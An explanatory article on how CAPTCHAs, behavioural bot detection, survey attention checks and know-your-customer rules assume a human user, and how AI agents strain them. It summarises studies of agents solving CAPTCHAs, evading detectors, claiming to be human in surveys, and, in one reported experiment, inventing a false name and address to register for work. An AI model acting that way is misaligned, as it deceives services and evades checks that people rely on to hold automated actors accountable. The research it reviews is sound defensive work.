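# Identity and verification systems that assume a human user, and how AI agents strain them

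## What identity and verification checks assume about people

Online identity and verification checks are the procedures that websites, banks and platforms use to decide whom they are dealing with and what to let that party do. They include passwords, passport scans, distorted-text puzzles, signature boxes and limits on how many tickets one customer may buy. Their designers mostly assumed that the user would be a person, but automated requests made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, according to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026). Much of this automated traffic comes from familiar kinds of crawlers and scripts. AI agents are newer and cause a different problem, because many of them are acting for a real customer.

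An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or posting, toward a goal someone gave it. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is the company or individual that runs the agent's software, and the service is the website, bank or platform that decides whether to accept a request. When someone asks OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to book a restaurant table, that person is the principal, OpenAI is the operator and the booking site is the service. A person who runs an agent on their own laptop is both principal and operator. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) cautions that using words like "principal" and "agent" does not make the software a legal person or settle who pays when it goes wrong.

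Authentication establishes who is making a request, as distinct from authorisation, which determines what they may do. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines authentication as a claimant proving possession and control of one or more authenticators (a password, a phone, a hardware key) bound to an account, in order to demonstrate that they are the subscriber behind it. The check establishes only that the claimant controls the authenticator, and the system assumes that the claimant is a particular person. The glossary makes this assumption explicit in its entry for "subject", a word that could cover an organisation, a device or software, but in these guidelines "a subject is a natural person".

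A later NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project that would treat identification, authorisation, delegation (a principal's grant of limited authority to an agent) and logging as separate problems. The project would initially cover only agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they reach. It would leave for later external agents from untrusted sources, which include nearly every agent that a public website encounters.

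HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic, has never required a human user. In *HTTP Semantics*, Fielding (2021) lists household appliances, light bulbs and firmware update scripts among the programs that send web requests, and notes that being such a program "does not imply that there is a human user directly interacting" with it. W3C TAG, the architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, names generative AI systems alongside browsers as software that can act for a user on the web.

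Site owners added the assumption of a human user one layer up, for practical reasons. The search engine AltaVista introduced the first web verification puzzle in 1997, according to *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* in Communications of the ACM. Such puzzles are used to keep programs from taking free email accounts, posting spam and fake comments, copying content or getting round limits on concert tickets. Site owners mainly wanted to limit volume and abuse, and checking for a human was a convenient proxy because one person can do only so much of either.

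### Six facts that used to arrive together

A person filling in a form supplies several facts at once, so a service could check one of them and assume the rest. That assumption can fail if an agent fills in the form, because one of those facts can then be true without the others.

1. Presence: a human is acting at this moment.
2. Legal identity: the party is a particular person or company that the law recognises, under a name that someone can look up.
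3. Uniqueness: this participant is not the same one who signed up five minutes ago under another name.
4. Consent: the person understood what the service asked and agreed to it.
5. Accountability: somebody will answer for the act afterwards, by paying, losing the account or appearing in court.
6. Limited speed: whoever is acting can read, type and click only so fast, and eventually goes to bed.

Some standards already make some of these distinctions. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the draft specification for passkeys (sign-in keys held on a phone, computer or security key), defines user presence, user verification and user consent separately. A test of user presence, typically a touch on the device, gives a yes-or-no result. User verification, by PIN or fingerprint for instance, aims to tell one user from another, though several people may know the same PIN. User consent "encompasses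 reading and understanding prompts", and a touch only indicates it. Yet the document's introduction describes a successful sign-in as proof of "the presence and consent" of the user who registered the key. Treating a sign-in as proof of consent did little harm while the person touching the device was also the person reading the screen.

Legal identity and accountability can be separated from presence just as easily, and were long before AI. Solicitors, carers and accountants already deal with services on other people's behalf, usually through specialist routes, as Loosemore observes. A solicitor is a person whom a client can sue, but Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that an agent has no legal personhood and that its identity derives from a human or an organisation. If nobody can trace the agent's identity back to that human or organisation, the service can't hold anyone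 accountable for what the agent did.

Uniqueness and speed are closely tied. In a Sybil attack, one actor controls many identities in a system that treats each identity as a separate participant, such as one voter casting a thousand ballots. The term comes from Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks. *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a logically centralised authority such attacks are always possible, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about how evenly the participants share resources and how well they coordinate. It opens with a remark by Judith Donath that, some claim, people can have as many electronic personas as they have "time and energy" to create. Most people had little of either to spare, and many sites quietly relied on that limit. Software loosens it a great deal. Otsuka and colleagues note that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous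 instances. Each additional persona therefore takes less human effort, and the main remaining expense is computing.

### Declared, undeclared, and holding its own account

How much a service can learn about an agent depends on how the agent arrives.

A declared agent acting for a person tells the service that it is software. ChatGPT Agent also attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, which the receiving site can check against a published key. The signature identifies whose software is calling, but not the person it is acting for or whether that person allowed a given purchase. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a verified agent identity also does not establish that an AI model is taking part in the exchange, since an ordinary script can use the same identity.

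An undeclared agent inside a person's logged-in session is much harder to deal with. It may operate the person's own browser or phone, in which case the service receives the same cookies, account identity and device signals as it would from the person. Loosemore advises treating a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, and no longer as proof that a human performed the action. Software may sometimes detect automation from behaviour, but it cannot reliably establish whether the account holder asked for it.

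An agent can also have its own account. Some platforms are meant only for agents, but according to *aCAPTCHA* (2026) none of them checks that its users are agents, so a human can pose as one. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (secret strings that give programs access) and the rest on credentials inherited from humans. It can also be unclear who the account holder is, because an operator can change an agent's instructions, tools and underlying model while keeping the account name. The agent has no fingerprint or face to link the later version to the earlier one.

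There is no good count of how much traffic falls into each case, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) surveys what developers document. It covers 30 deployed agents, chosen from 95 candidates: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. To qualify, a product had to be publicly available, general-purpose and able to do most of a task unaided, and either the product or its developer had to be prominent. The researchers filled in 45 fields per agent from public material, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. They did not test how the agents behave. The data are current as of 31 December 2025.

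They found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents tell end users or third parties by default that they are AI. Seven publish both a stable User-Agent string (the text a program uses to identify itself to a website) and the network address ranges they use, which a site can use to check an agent's declared identity. Six explicitly present themselves as the Chrome browser, connecting from residential or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

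The figure of 21 is easy to overinterpret because it counts missing documentation, and some of those products may disclose their nature in practice. It also combines disclosure to people with disclosure to websites, and enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the businesses that deploy them. The six products that resemble ordinary browsers are stronger evidence, because the researchers recorded a documented practice rather than missing documentation. Some developers also defend this practice on principle. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that AI assistants fetching content for users "work just like a human assistant".

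### One errand, gate by gate

Suppose Ines tells an agent to open an account with a ticket seller, buy one ticket for Friday's concert and accept the terms. The agent runs on its operator's servers, and nobody involved has bad intentions.

The first request from Ines's agent reaches the seller from a data centre. Porcelli writes that for most of the web's history, sites counted one address as one user. Here, a few hundred other people's agents may share the address with Ines's. If the seller's filter lets the request through, the sign-up page shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The CAPTCHA tests whether a person is present, but software now solves many such puzzles. The seller then emails a code as a rough check that each account belongs to a different person, on the assumption that one mailbox means about one person. An agent with access to Ines's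 mail can copy the code across in a second.

The concert has named tickets, so the seller checks the buyer's legal identity by requesting a photograph of an identity card. NIST separates validation, which checks whether the evidence is authentic, from verification, which checks whether the applicant is its rightful owner. The agent has no legal identity of its own, but it can upload Ines's genuine card and pass validation. It has no face to match against the picture, so Ines would have to return to her phone for a live selfie check.

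The agent then ticks the box to accept the terms. Ines did agree, in a sense, when she gave the instruction, but she had not seen the terms. This is unremarkable at the protocol level, because Fielding allows software to satisfy a requirement for user confirmation through choices the user configured in advance. Whether such choices can also be the basis for a contract is a legal question.

The seller allows four tickets per account, and Ines's agent buys one at the checkout. The rule limits how many tickets a person can buy only if opening a second account is tedious. It is tedious for Ines, but a reseller's agents can open accounts all night. The rule assumes that each account belongs to a different person and that users act at human speed, and it does little when those assumptions are false.

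Finally, Ines's bank asks her to approve the payment with a passkey. Her touch on the phone is the first verifiable sign of a human since she gave the instruction. Whether she also consented to this seat at this price depends on what the prompt displayed.

If the seat turns out to be behind a pillar and Ines disputes the charge, the issue is whether she is accountable for the purchase. NIST defines non-repudiation as protection against someone "falsely denying having performed a particular transaction". Ines can truthfully say that she did not pick the seat, although she sent the agent that did, and a log of clicks from her account would not show which of them made the choice.

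The checks an agent meets depend on where it works and whose name it uses. If it had worked in Ines's own browser, where she was already logged in to an account with the seller, it would not have had to sign up, and the seller would probably have noticed nothing until the payment. An agent trying to register in its own name would have failed at the identity card check.

### Two ways for a check to fail

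A check can admit someone it should stop, as when the reseller's hundredth account gets through because each account, on its own, looks like a customer's. It can also stop a legitimate delegate. The seller's filter turns away Ines's agent because of its address, and the seller loses a sale. Today's bot defences are prone to this second error. Loosemore writes that they can identify suspicious or unusually busy traffic but cannot detect whether a real customer asked the software to act.

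With the same evidence, a stricter filter generally admits fewer visitors by mistake but blocks more by mistake. This burdens people as well as agents. Communications of the ACM describes users who face extra rounds of puzzles because they switched on a virtual private network, and systems that make no allowance for slow responses or for sensory and cognitive impairments. These users have an unusually good reason to send an agent, but a filter that blocks agents removes that option too.

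What counts as an error depends on what the service needs to establish. A ticket seller may lose nothing when an agent passes a presence test, since it needs a paying customer and a working limit on quantity. An online examination, however, needs the candidate to be the one answering. Porcelli's proposed scheme explicitly gives up the requirement that a person be present but keeps the cap on how many visitors one person can count as. A person may let a program act within that person's own quota, and the site turns away only programs that nobody vouches for.

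Kevin Gosschalk, whose company Arkose Labs sells verification systems, told Communications of the ACM that the industry should focus on bad behaviour rather than on whether traffic is human. That suits services that can recognise bad behaviour as it happens. But a ticket bought for resale looks the same at the checkout as one bought for a fan, and the seller can tell them apart only by knowing how many other tickets the buyer holds.

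## Tests of human presence: CAPTCHAs and behavioural detection

The CAPTCHA is the most familiar test of human presence. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". According to Communications of the ACM, a research lab at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name a few years after AltaVista's first puzzle.

A CAPTCHA relies on a task being easy for people and hard for machines. A program sets the task and marks the answer, and the site's owner infers from a correct answer that a person gave it. That inference becomes unreliable once software can solve the task too, but the owner may not notice, because correct answers keep arriving.

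Attackers can get past even a CAPTCHA that only humans can solve. They have long paid CAPTCHA farms, where low-wage workers solve the puzzles by hand. A puzzle solved this way shows that a human was present somewhere, but that person has nothing to do with the account it was solved for.

### From distorted letters to risk scores

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted text. As programs learned to read it, designers moved to picture puzzles, and then to monitoring visitors' behaviour in the background. Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely deployed service, now combines picture puzzles with background monitoring. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) describes how its current versions work.

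In version 2 of Google's reCAPTCHA, the visitor ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot". Google's risk analysis computes a reputation score for the session from the browser's characteristics, cookies and browsing history. Visitors with a high score pass at once, and the rest get a picture puzzle. They see nine separate images or one photograph cut into sixteen squares, and must select every image or square that contains a given object, such as a fire hydrant. Version 3 normally displays nothing. It returns a score between 0.0 (highly suspicious) and 1.0 (very likely human), and the site's owner chooses the threshold. Visitors who fall below it may get a picture puzzle.

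The move to reputation changed what the test measures. An old Google account with an ordinary browsing history is good evidence that a person has used this browser for years, but much weaker evidence about who is clicking now. An agent working inside Ines's browser would inherit her reputation and might never be shown a puzzle, while Ines, on a new laptop with no cookies, might be shown several.

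### How well agents solve the puzzles

The broadest recent measurement is *HLL*, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification" (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark tested eight AI models as agents on ten families of CAPTCHA, including typing out distorted text, dragging a slider into alignment, clicking icons in a given order and restoring a scrambled picture. Each agent looked at the page, acted and checked the result, repeating these steps until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or moves.

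On clean pages, where only the final answer counted, average success ranged from 9.4% for Qwen-Max to 90.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73.8% and GPT-5.4 at 70.0%. Success varied widely between CAPTCHA families. Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer distinguishes humans from AI models, since four models scored 100% and a fifth nearly 98%. Clicking icons in order was much harder, and the best model scored 55.5%.

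Five puzzle families had a harder version, and on those Opus 4.6's success rate fell from about 98% to 62%. Surrounding the puzzle with irrelevant or deceptive page content lowered its success rate by about eleven percentage points on average but hardly affected GPT-5.4.

Scores fell most when the benchmark also checked how the puzzles were solved. In eight of the puzzle families, an attempt counted only if the answer was right and the record of clicks, drags and page changes satisfied rules for that type of puzzle. On those eight families, Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, GPT-5.4 from 65.8% to 26.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.3% to 45.0%. If Opus 4.6 was still finding as many right answers as before, nearly three-quarters of them failed the rules.

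That is encouraging for defenders, but the size of the drop depends on these rules as well as on these agents, because the researchers wrote the rules themselves and HLL does not reproduce the full detection systems that commercial services run. The agents have also improved quickly. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested one existing agent framework on process-checked puzzles and found that success rose from 11.1% with GPT-5.4 to 66.7% with GPT-5.5, and from 38.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.1% with Opus 4.8.

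### Why a mediocre solver passes

HLL is a laboratory environment, whereas Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested the real reCAPTCHA on demonstration pages and live login pages. Their program used free image-recognition models running on an ordinary laptop, and it passed 463 of 500 sessions (92.6%). They started each session in a fresh browser with no Google account or history, so the program had to solve the image puzzles without any help from reputation. The median successful session took three puzzles and 57 seconds.

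The result is striking because the models were so weak. On a separate set of puzzles that the researchers labelled by hand, the models got every square right in only 58% of nine-image puzzles and 43.5% of single-photograph puzzles. Even so, this accuracy gives a high pass rate on a site that allows retries. If a solver succeeds 58% of the time, tries are independent, and one success in three is enough, the chance of failing all three is 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 7%, so the solver passes about 93% of the time.

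That sum is close to the measured 92.6% only by coincidence. In real sessions, the program could try up to 20 puzzles and often faced several before it passed. Tries within a session are not independent, since the risk score carries over, and Google appears to mark more leniently than the researchers did. Most failed sessions reached the 20-puzzle limit, which the researchers attribute to the risk system continuing to serve puzzles to a suspicious visitor.

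Allowing only one try would also block real people, who sometimes miss squares. If a person gets a puzzle right 85% of the time (a figure chosen for illustration), the limit would turn away 15% of customers and still admit this solver more than half the time.

Software had been defeating image CAPTCHAs for a decade. In 2016, Sivakorn and two colleagues solved about 71% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles. In 2025, a system called Halligan solved 61% of puzzles across 26 types, at 2.4 cents a puzzle in fees for a commercial model. The new study removes that fee and shows that the strongest model isn't necessarily the best tool. Claude Sonnet 5 got 95.5% of the nine-image puzzles right, but it cost an average of 15 cents or more per puzzle and was often so slow that live sessions expired.

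### Telling agents apart by how they behave

If CAPTCHA answers no longer distinguish people from software, how a visitor types and scrolls may still do so. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded what visitors did, and had seven browsing agents use it to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent did about 1,000 runs. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers.

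The researchers then trained a classifier to identify which of the eight groups a visit came from, using browser fingerprints (properties such as screen size, fonts and time zone) and behavioural fingerprints (records of typing, scrolling and pointer movement). They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its identifications that are right with the share of cases it finds, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.999 with behavioural fingerprints alone, but about 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, since several agents run in the same browser on the same kind of machine.

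An agent's pointer jumped straight to its target, while people left a continuous trail. Some agents entered a whole passage of text at once, and others typed with gaps of a few milliseconds between keystrokes. People typed more slowly and far more irregularly, and both differences are useful for detection. The agents also scrolled in discrete jumps.

Wang and colleagues compared their classifier with the bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan, which many small sites use. Their classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's controls blocked only Manus. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself. An operator who saw this result would conclude that an agent can avoid being blocked by not identifying itself.

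The seven-to-one comparison is not quite fair to Cloudflare, because the classifier had trained on hundreds of runs by these same agents doing these same tasks, while Cloudflare's free controls are aimed largely at crawlers. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints brought it back above 0.93. The classifier can also identify only the agents it has trained on.

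Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, got a similar result by adding network evidence, such as the way a program opens an encrypted connection. They separated six agent systems, human visitors and conventional crawlers with 100% accuracy in a controlled test. But after three requests their F1 score was not much above 0.6. The combined classifier in FP-Agent needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, which is longer than many logins take.

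These differences may not last. Agents' pointers jump to a button because developers built these products to finish tasks, and a curved path doesn't help with that, but software could produce one. Wang and colleagues found that the agents did not actively try to evade detection, but expect an arms race if sites start to rely on behaviour. Mauro Migliardi of Padua University told Communications of the ACM that AI can already emulate natural keyboard and mouse movements. If sites turn away anything that types like a machine, criminals will have a reason to make their agents type like people, and so will operators with paying, law-abiding customers.

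An AI agent that reads and types at a human pace to pass as a person gives up much of its speed, which for some kinds of abuse is the whole advantage of using an agent.

### Who gets blocked

The F1 score of 0.999 comes from a test in which agents made up most of the visits, so it doesn't show that few real users would be mistaken for agents. On a site where nearly everyone is human, even a small error rate among people produces many such mistakes.

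Take a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, and give it 100,000 visits.

| Agents as a share of visits | Agents blocked | People blocked | People as a share of those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |

The detector is the same in every row. In the middle row, where one visitor in a hundred is an agent, about half of the blocked visits come from people. Some of the blocked agents are welcome too. If half of the 950 were shopping for real customers, then 1,465 of the 1,940 blocked visits, about three-quarters, would be ones the site's operator wanted.

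The mistakes also affect some people more than others. FP-Agent's human sample was 56 undergraduates, which leaves out most of the variety in how people use computers. Someone who navigates by keyboard leaves no pointer trail, and dictated text or a password from a password manager can appear in a box all at once. The same patterns distinguished the agents from the human sample. Communications of the ACM notes that even reCAPTCHA version 3, which usually has no puzzle to solve, is difficult for disabled users.

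CAPTCHA puzzles also burden the people who pass them. Searles and colleagues documented that burden in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), before most of the agents described here existed. The puzzles used to provide some protection in return. Now an agent acting for someone who struggles with the pictures may well solve them, then be rejected because of how it moves the pointer.

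Better detection makes things worse for agents acting legitimately on a user's behalf. FP-Agent says its classifier identifies agents regardless of intent, so it would put Ines's ticket-buying agent in the same class as a reseller's. A site could use such a classifier to route agents to a separate queue or apply different limits to them. Blocking them makes sense only where the site needs a human to perform the task.

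### Attention checks in surveys

Survey research is one of those places, because researchers who want to know what people think need answers from people.

Survey designers rely on attention checks, questions that any careful reader gets right, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on the third line. They designed them to catch bored people and crude bots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, argues that the checks came to depend on the broader assumption that a coherent response comes from a human.

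To test this, Westwood built a synthetic respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini model. Each run gave it a made-up person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party, and it kept a memory of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. Its instructions were a single general prompt of about 500 words, with no guidance on particular questions. Westwood gave the respondent 20 attention checks from the research literature, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made no errors on 18 of the 20 checks.

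He also tried the reverse, using tasks that are easy for an AI model but beyond most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The program declined 97.7% of them. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

*The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent doesn't need a strong model to pass a survey's attention checks. Three small open models, each running on a single machine, passed the checks embedded in a mock survey's question pages in every run. They passed partly because the page's underlying code labels every question type and option for any program that reads it.

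Westwood's experiment has a gap between what it measured and what its title suggests. To save time he generated the answers directly, without sending them through the part of the program that imitates mouse movements and typing, and he did not run the 6,000 trials on a live survey panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, press this point. Finishing one survey is a much smaller feat, they argue, than surviving in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's account history, devices and behaviour over many surveys. (PNAS, which had published Westwood's article, rejected the reply. One of its authors works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it.)

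In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 detection tests into a survey and first gave it to 211 people in person to measure how often real humans fail. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of people failed them. Five worked well, and only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of those five. The best of them examined typing.

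The failure rate on seven online platforms ranged from 6.0% at Prolific, statistically indistinguishable from the in-person group, to 41.0% at CloudResearch's service for recruiting from Mechanical Turk. These rates do not directly measure the share of agents, because people who look up answers or paste text can also fail. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reported on another analysis, whose answer to the headline's question was "not yet", though it again had two Prolific employees among its authors.

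The researchers also invited experts to beat the tests. Six agents built by experts who had not seen the survey failed every time, as did three commercial agents working alone. The tests therefore held up better than the arms-race argument might suggest. A seventh expert, who knew the tests fully and could practise against them, produced an agent that the researchers never detected, although for legal reasons it did not attempt the reCAPTCHA test. The tests' effectiveness seems to depend a good deal on secrecy. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests.

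Asking respondents whether they are human also has some value. The browsing agents in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys that were not meant for them. The question screens out mainstream products whose users have not told them to lie, but Westwood's instructions led seven of nine models to claim to be human.

Confirming that a human is present does not guarantee genuine answers. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. In many of these cases, a model may have been writing the answer even though a human was present. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports on people abroad who would pass any genuine test of presence but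 fill in surveys for money under false pretences. Some of them have little English, and researchers had mistaken their answers for the work of bots.

### Does a presence test only need to raise the cost?

Sivakorn and Gottlieb conclude that visual CAPTCHAs may no longer be useful. Defenders usually reply that nobody expected CAPTCHAs to be unbeatable. Anyone willing to pay could always use a CAPTCHA farm, but a test that slightly raises the cost of each fake account can still make a million of them unprofitable.

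Abuse is profitable when the gain from one success, multiplied by the chance of getting through, exceeds the cost of an attempt. Westwood put the cost of completing a survey with a commercial model at about 5 cents, against typical pay of $1.50. At those prices, a survey panel would have to catch 29 of every 30 attempts to make the fraud unprofitable.

That leaves out what happens to an attacker who gets caught. If the panel closes the account, the attacker must replace it at some cost a, and abuse pays only when p × v is greater than c + (1 − p) × a. With Westwood's figures and a detector that works half the time, fraud stops paying once a new account costs more than $1.40. This supports Rothschild and colleagues' point about managed panels, that even a mediocre detector can be enough if accounts are hard to replace. But the presence test then only triggers the account closure, and the difficulty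 of replacing the account provides most of the deterrence.

The best evidence for the cost-raising view is the agent that Zhang and colleagues could not detect. It took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in about 8, and it cost $6.23 to run, more than the $1 the survey paid.

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that these tests don't reliably detect AI agents. The researchers ran nine agent set-ups through a survey 40 times each. Three used free models on a local computer, with electricity as the only running cost, and the rest cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Cloudflare's detection caught none of the nine. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA flagged some set-ups in every run and others in none. The free agents were competitive with the commercial ones.

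The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Every one of Rilla's set-ups failed at least one check, and the free agents' written answers differed most from people's. Zhang's agent went undetected but was expensive. There is no obvious reason for undetectable agents to remain expensive. Rilla and colleagues did not try to tune their agents against the checks, and the cost of running a model of given ability has tended to fall.

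Solving picture puzzles automatically already takes very little time or money. At the speeds Sivakorn and Gottlieb measured, one laptop could pass roughly 800 reCAPTCHA sessions a day using a trivial amount of electricity. That would still be slow for a spammer who needs ten million accounts, but a ticket reseller who needs a hundred would have them in about three hours. A million visitors who each spend ten seconds on a puzzle lose almost 2,800 hours in total, so at many sites the puzzles probably burden customers more than attackers.

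Raising the cost deters only people who want the survey fee or a similarly small reward. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false respondents would have reversed the leader in each of seven national polls taken in the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Fifty-two runs of the $6.23 agent cost $324. Getting 52 accounts into a panel, and then into the sample, would be harder and more expensive, but someone trying to change a poll's result isn't weighing that expense against a dollar of survey pay.

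Westwood considers checking respondents' identity documents, much as some sites verify age. He notes that the check could confirm that a human starts the survey but would not guarantee that the same human finishes it.

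## Legal identity: know-your-customer rules

Banks have checked identity documents for decades to comply with know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which legally require financial firms to establish who their customers are and monitor how accounts are used. The rules are meant to stop criminals from moving money under false names or hiding behind other people and companies. A bank complies by knowing who is responsible for an account, even if it doesn't know which person or program is operating it.

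### What a US bank collects and checks

The main US rule, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to have procedures that give it a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer".

Before opening an account, the bank must obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. It must verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after opening, so some customers can use an account before the bank has finished checking. It may rely on documents, on other methods, such as contacting the customer, comparing the details with a credit agency's records and asking other banks for references, or on both. The bank also checks the customer against government lists of suspected terrorists, and it keeps the identifying information for five years after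 the account closes. It needs a procedure for cases where it can't form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, including rules on when to refuse or close the account.

The rule does not require a human to be present. Banks must plan for customers who never appear in person, and they can accept customers that are not human, such as corporations, partnerships and trusts.

| | Individual | Company | AI agent, in its own name |
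|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Legal name | Registered name | A label that its operator chose |
| Date of birth | Required | Not required | None |
| Address | Usually a home or business street address | Place of business or other physical location | Perhaps a data centre |
| Identification number | Taxpayer number or, for foreigners, a passport or similar number | Taxpayer number or, for some foreign firms, official proof that the business exists | None |
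| Typical document | Passport or driving licence | Articles of incorporation, business licence or trust instrument | None |

A company can complete a know-your-customer form because a public registry confirms that it exists and a court can order it to pay. An AI agent can't, however capable it is, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person of any kind.

The regulations do cover accounts for someone or something without legal standing. According to Wolters Kluwer's compliance guide *"Customer Identification Program" or CIP*, a person who opens an account for a child, or for a civic club that is not a legal person, counts as the customer. An account that Ines opened for her shopping agent could plausibly work the same way. The bank would verify Ines and treat the agent's name on the account as a label.

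### Where the rules do insist on a human

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gives the international version of these duties in its Recommendation 10. Countries should forbid anonymous accounts and require financial firms to do four things:

1. Identify the customer and verify that identity from reliable, independent sources.
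2. Identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable steps to verify who that is.
3. Understand what the customer wants the relationship for.
4. Keep checking that the customer's transactions fit what the firm knows about them.

A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or for whom a transaction takes place. Without the requirement to identify the beneficial owner, a money launderer could form a company, show the bank its genuine registration papers and keep their own identity hidden.

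US regulations require most companies that open accounts to name every individual who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies. Under a separate control test, the company must also name one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. KYC rules therefore require human beings whom the authorities can find, but those people never have to operate the account themselves.

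A bank usually checks a customer's identity once, but it monitors the account for as long as it is open. Under the US federal rule on anti-money-laundering programmes, published in the eCFR, the bank must look for and report suspicious transactions and update its customer information as the risk warrants.

### Forged documents and synthetic faces

A bank that opens accounts online typically compares a photographed identity document with a live selfie, as Ines's ticket seller does. Generative AI can now produce both the document and the face. An attacker can hold a fake up to the camera or use virtual-camera software to feed a synthetic video straight into the bank's app. The personal details may be stolen, invented, or a mix of the two, such as a real taxpayer number under a false name. Fraud investigators call this mix a synthetic identity.

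FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned banks about deepfakes in a November 2024 alert. Banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identities apparently made by generative AI, then used them to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. FinCEN's warning signs included a third-party webcam plugin running during a live check and a customer photograph that matches one in an online gallery of AI-made faces. The banks' reports don't measure how many forgeries succeed, because banks report only the ones they notice.

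As a partial remedy, the identification rule already permits comparing the applicant's details with independent sources. This can expose a forged passport that looks perfect, because the forgery doesn't come with ten years of credit records. It also disadvantages people with thin records, such as the young and recent immigrants, who look much like synthetic identities to a credit agency. Johnny Ayers, in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, urges public bodies to verify identity instead of just validating documents. Ayers runs Socure, which sells identity verification, but his point agrees with NIST's older distinction between checking that evidence is genuine and checking that it belongs to the person presenting it.

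Most of this threat comes from people using generative tools, and it would exist even if nobody had built an AI agent. Agents make the labour of filling in the forms cheaper, and they may also lie without anyone telling them to forge a document. *Asking agents to make money to survive*, a post on the blog Inverted Passion, describes two runs in a simulated internet, where a second AI model invented the websites' replies. Each agent had instructions to make money "by any means necessary" before it ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. When a work platform asked for its real identity, the agent with a million tokens made up a name, a birth date, a US address and a phone number. The agent with ten thousand tokens refused to cheat and earned nothing.

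Two runs are weak evidence of how often agents do this, especially as both agents concluded they were in a simulation. But the problem is real, because an agent that tries to register for itself has no true answer to the question and must give up, hand the form to a person or make up an answer.

### Monitoring systems that expect human spending

Banks' monitoring software compares payments with fixed thresholds and with what is normal for the customer and for similar customers. People made most of the past payments that define what is normal, and they tend to buy lunch around midday and rarely make hundreds of purchases in a morning. An AI agent acting for an honest customer can look unusual because of when, where and especially how often it pays.

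*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes the problem for cryptocurrency payments made by software. Each payment is below nearly every value threshold, but the number of payments exceeds nearly every count threshold, so controls designed for human-scale payments handle them badly. Hodge works at TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis, but simple arithmetic supports the claim.

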